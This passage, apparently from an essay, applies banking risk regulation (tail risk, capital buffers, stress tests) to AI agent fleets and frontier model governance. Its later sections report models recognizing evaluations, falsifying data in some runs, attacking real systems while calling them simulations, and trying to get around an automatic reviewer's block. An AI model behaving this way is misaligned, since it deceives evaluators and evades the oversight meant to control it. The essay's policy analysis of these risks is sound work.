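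The theorem assumes that harms add up, that other safeguards can shrink recoverable harm towards zero, and that the company considers a finite list of attacks. Its crucial assumption is that review can't stop the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if reviewers can block some of these actions, review can partly replace prevention. In their example, reviewers who caught large and small cases equally well would have to block more than 98 percent of them to bring $148,000 below $2,500. That is demanding, but requiring a person's approval for every bank transfer might achieve it. The theorem therefore supports stopping irreversible harm before it happens, either by removing a permission or by requiring very reliable approval, and is a good argument for using worst-case findings to decide permissions.

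### Copies that fail together

A bank can lend to different industries, but a company's agents often all run on one model. Nagaraj and Lee analyze a large fleet that shares a fault. If the fault occurs with probability p and costs each agent M, and other incidents cost each agent μ on average, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

as the fleet grows, provided that p is no larger than 1 − τ. Suppose a faulty update has a 0.5 percent chance of occurring in a month and would cost $10,000 per agent, while other incidents average $20. The expected cost is $70 per agent, but the average over the worst 1 percent of months is $5,020. Adding more agents doesn't bring it down. Without the shared fault, it would approach $20.

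Running several different models, as a bank spreads its lending, helps with a fault in one of them but may not be enough. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents running different models can still acquire a common risk if they rely on one another more under stress.

They also model a failure that spreads along connections between agents. Its spread depends on the average number of connections per agent multiplied by the chance that a failure passes along each one. With six connections and a 10 percent chance, the product is 0.6 and outbreaks stay small. With a 30 percent chance, it is 1.8 and an outbreak can reach about 73 percent of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into ten isolated groups would limit that to about 7 percent. The calculation assumes random connections, which real fleets won't have, but it suggests that a company can reduce its tail risk by changing how its agents communicate as well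 as by changing the AI model.

### Buffers made of controls

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows more of the Basel system and applies it to the AI systems that developers use internally:

| Bank mechanism | Proposed AI version |
|---|---|
| Capital in proportion to risk | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier systems |
| Surcharges for banks whose failure would spread | Stricter rules for the most important developers |
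| Buffers that rise in a credit boom | Controls that tighten when capabilities advance quickly |
| Standard public disclosures | Reports on computing power, test results and incidents |
| Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model |
| Technical staff at central banks | A government unit that can check developers' claims |

The strictness of the controls would depend on three metrics. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) multiplies a model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and its reach. Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the hours experts have spent trying to break the model, with more weight for hours from independent testers with deeper access. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) rates from 0 to 1 how consistently the model behaves under pressure.

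In Mehta's example, a model has an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the cut-off of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. But the developer has disclosed little about the model's access to tools, so the autonomy score is uncertain. The regulator uses the upper end of the range for autonomy and reach, which raises the ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the strictest tier. Its testers have worked 1,680 hours, but only 588 count after weighting, and 1,000 are required. The developer then has to suspend the model's ability to change production code until an independent audit is complete.

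Penalizing secrecy is a good idea and would work with other metrics too, but these metrics fit the three decisions less well. ECAR measures exposure but not how likely the model is to misbehave. CRTH measures effort, but a thousand hours of a search that almost never succeeds would provide little evidence of safety. ARS averages results from adversarial prompts and long agent tasks, which is the pooling error. The example model scores 0.62 because it consistently refuses attacks but behaves worse on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions, a difference an engineer would need to know about but couldn't learn from the score.

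Mehta expects developers to game the metrics and proposes standard scoring tables that would work like the Basel output floor. Mehta also considers the objection that the system might import "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make bank rules work. Mehta replies that regulators should treat the metrics as measurements to test and correct in a voluntary pilot, which is a fair answer for a pilot but would be a poor reason to make the metrics binding now.

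### Setting a limit in advance

Banks know their limits before they measure their losses, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers do the same. A developer, or preferably a regulator, would first set a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10 percent chance per year that a model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. Experts would then work out which test results indicate a risk near that level and how well the safeguards must perform if a model gets those results. The paper cites aviation as a precedent. The US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

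A developer can state its tolerance as an expected loss or as a limit on the chance of a loss of a given size. Campos and colleagues prefer probability times severity per unit of time, which is an expected loss, but their own example limits the chance of a given loss, which is much closer to value-at-risk. A developer needs that kind of limit for rare, very large losses, because expected loss can hide them. A 10 percent chance of losing $10 million and a 0.001 percent chance of losing $100 billion both have an expected loss of $1 million, although only the $100 billion loss could ruin a large company. Expected loss is better for pricing.

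Few developers have stated either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies, and all 12 scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Many of the policies used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition for them.

### Short histories and frequent changes

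A bank may have decades of default records, while a developer has months of data on a new model. But developers can run different models through the same tasks, whereas a bank can't repeat last year with different borrowers. OpenAI, for example, ran two models through the same 54,218 tasks.

This works well for ordinary use but badly for attacks, because attackers look for methods that aren't in the data. For whole fleets of agents, Nagaraj and Lee suggest measuring how much damage the agents could do if an attack occurred, and how much of it the company's safeguards could contain in time. Like a stress loss, this doesn't require estimating how likely the event is.

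Frequent model changes make old numbers less useful. Nagaraj and Lee would treat every new version as a reason to test again, which is expensive but possible. Published reports lag behind. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events only up to July 15, and thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this gap now seems long. Rates and tails go out of date fastest. A design change can stay effective much longer, because an agent with no route to the internet can't attack outside systems, whichever model it runs on.

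### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a loan, a model might behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research, an independent tester, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the maximum. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra recognized so many tests that Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

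One way to check is to leave out the tasks in which a model shows signs of recognizing the test. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra showed such signs in 9.6 percent of tasks and Sol in 2.8 percent. When OpenAI excluded these tasks, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol, so the comparison between the two models holds up fairly well. Astra's absolute rate of severe flags is less certain, because a model can recognize a test without writing this down. Transformer points out that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so the true share of tasks in which it recognized the test may be higher.

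When a model recognizes a test, a bad result can also be less informative. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation. If it attacks only when it is right about that, the 60 attacks in 499 runs overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 also called its surroundings a simulation while it was attacking real systems. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. A company would therefore be unwise to keep a dangerous permission on the grounds that the model believed it was in a simulation.

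Nagaraj and Lee say that banking has no equivalent of this problem. The macro hedges that banks bought to suit the stress test come fairly close, but supervisors could find them among the banks' assets. Testers have no comparably reliable way to find out why a model behaved well.

### Should published AI tests bind?

Barr would stop using stress tests to set capital, because banks prepare for a test when its results can cost them money. A developer whose release depends on a published test has the same incentive and can go further by training its model on similar questions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has a separate section on contamination and "Goodharting", in which people aim at a measure and it stops measuring what they care about.

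This part of Barr's case also applies to AI, but the legal part doesn't. The Federal Reserve has to open its models to public comment because they set a legal requirement, whereas an AI developer can make a test binding and keep the questions secret. OpenAI now has alignment tests that can block Astra models from internal use. It also built some of its published tests after Astra's training had ended. In one of these, an automatic reviewer has just blocked an unsafe action by the model. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's result here is better evidence than a perfect score on a familiar test.

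However, outsiders can't check a secret test, so an independent body could hold the questions and publish the method, the number of attempts and the results. A failure in a realistic test is usually stronger evidence than a pass, so a failure could be enough to block a release even if a pass isn't enough to permit one. If the developer then retrained the model, the testers would need new questions, because otherwise the developer could keep training until the model passed.

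Binding commitments also give developers a reason to be vague. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, so a developer that publishes a measurable limit takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Legislators could remove the advantage of being vague by requiring every large developer to state its limits in numbers.
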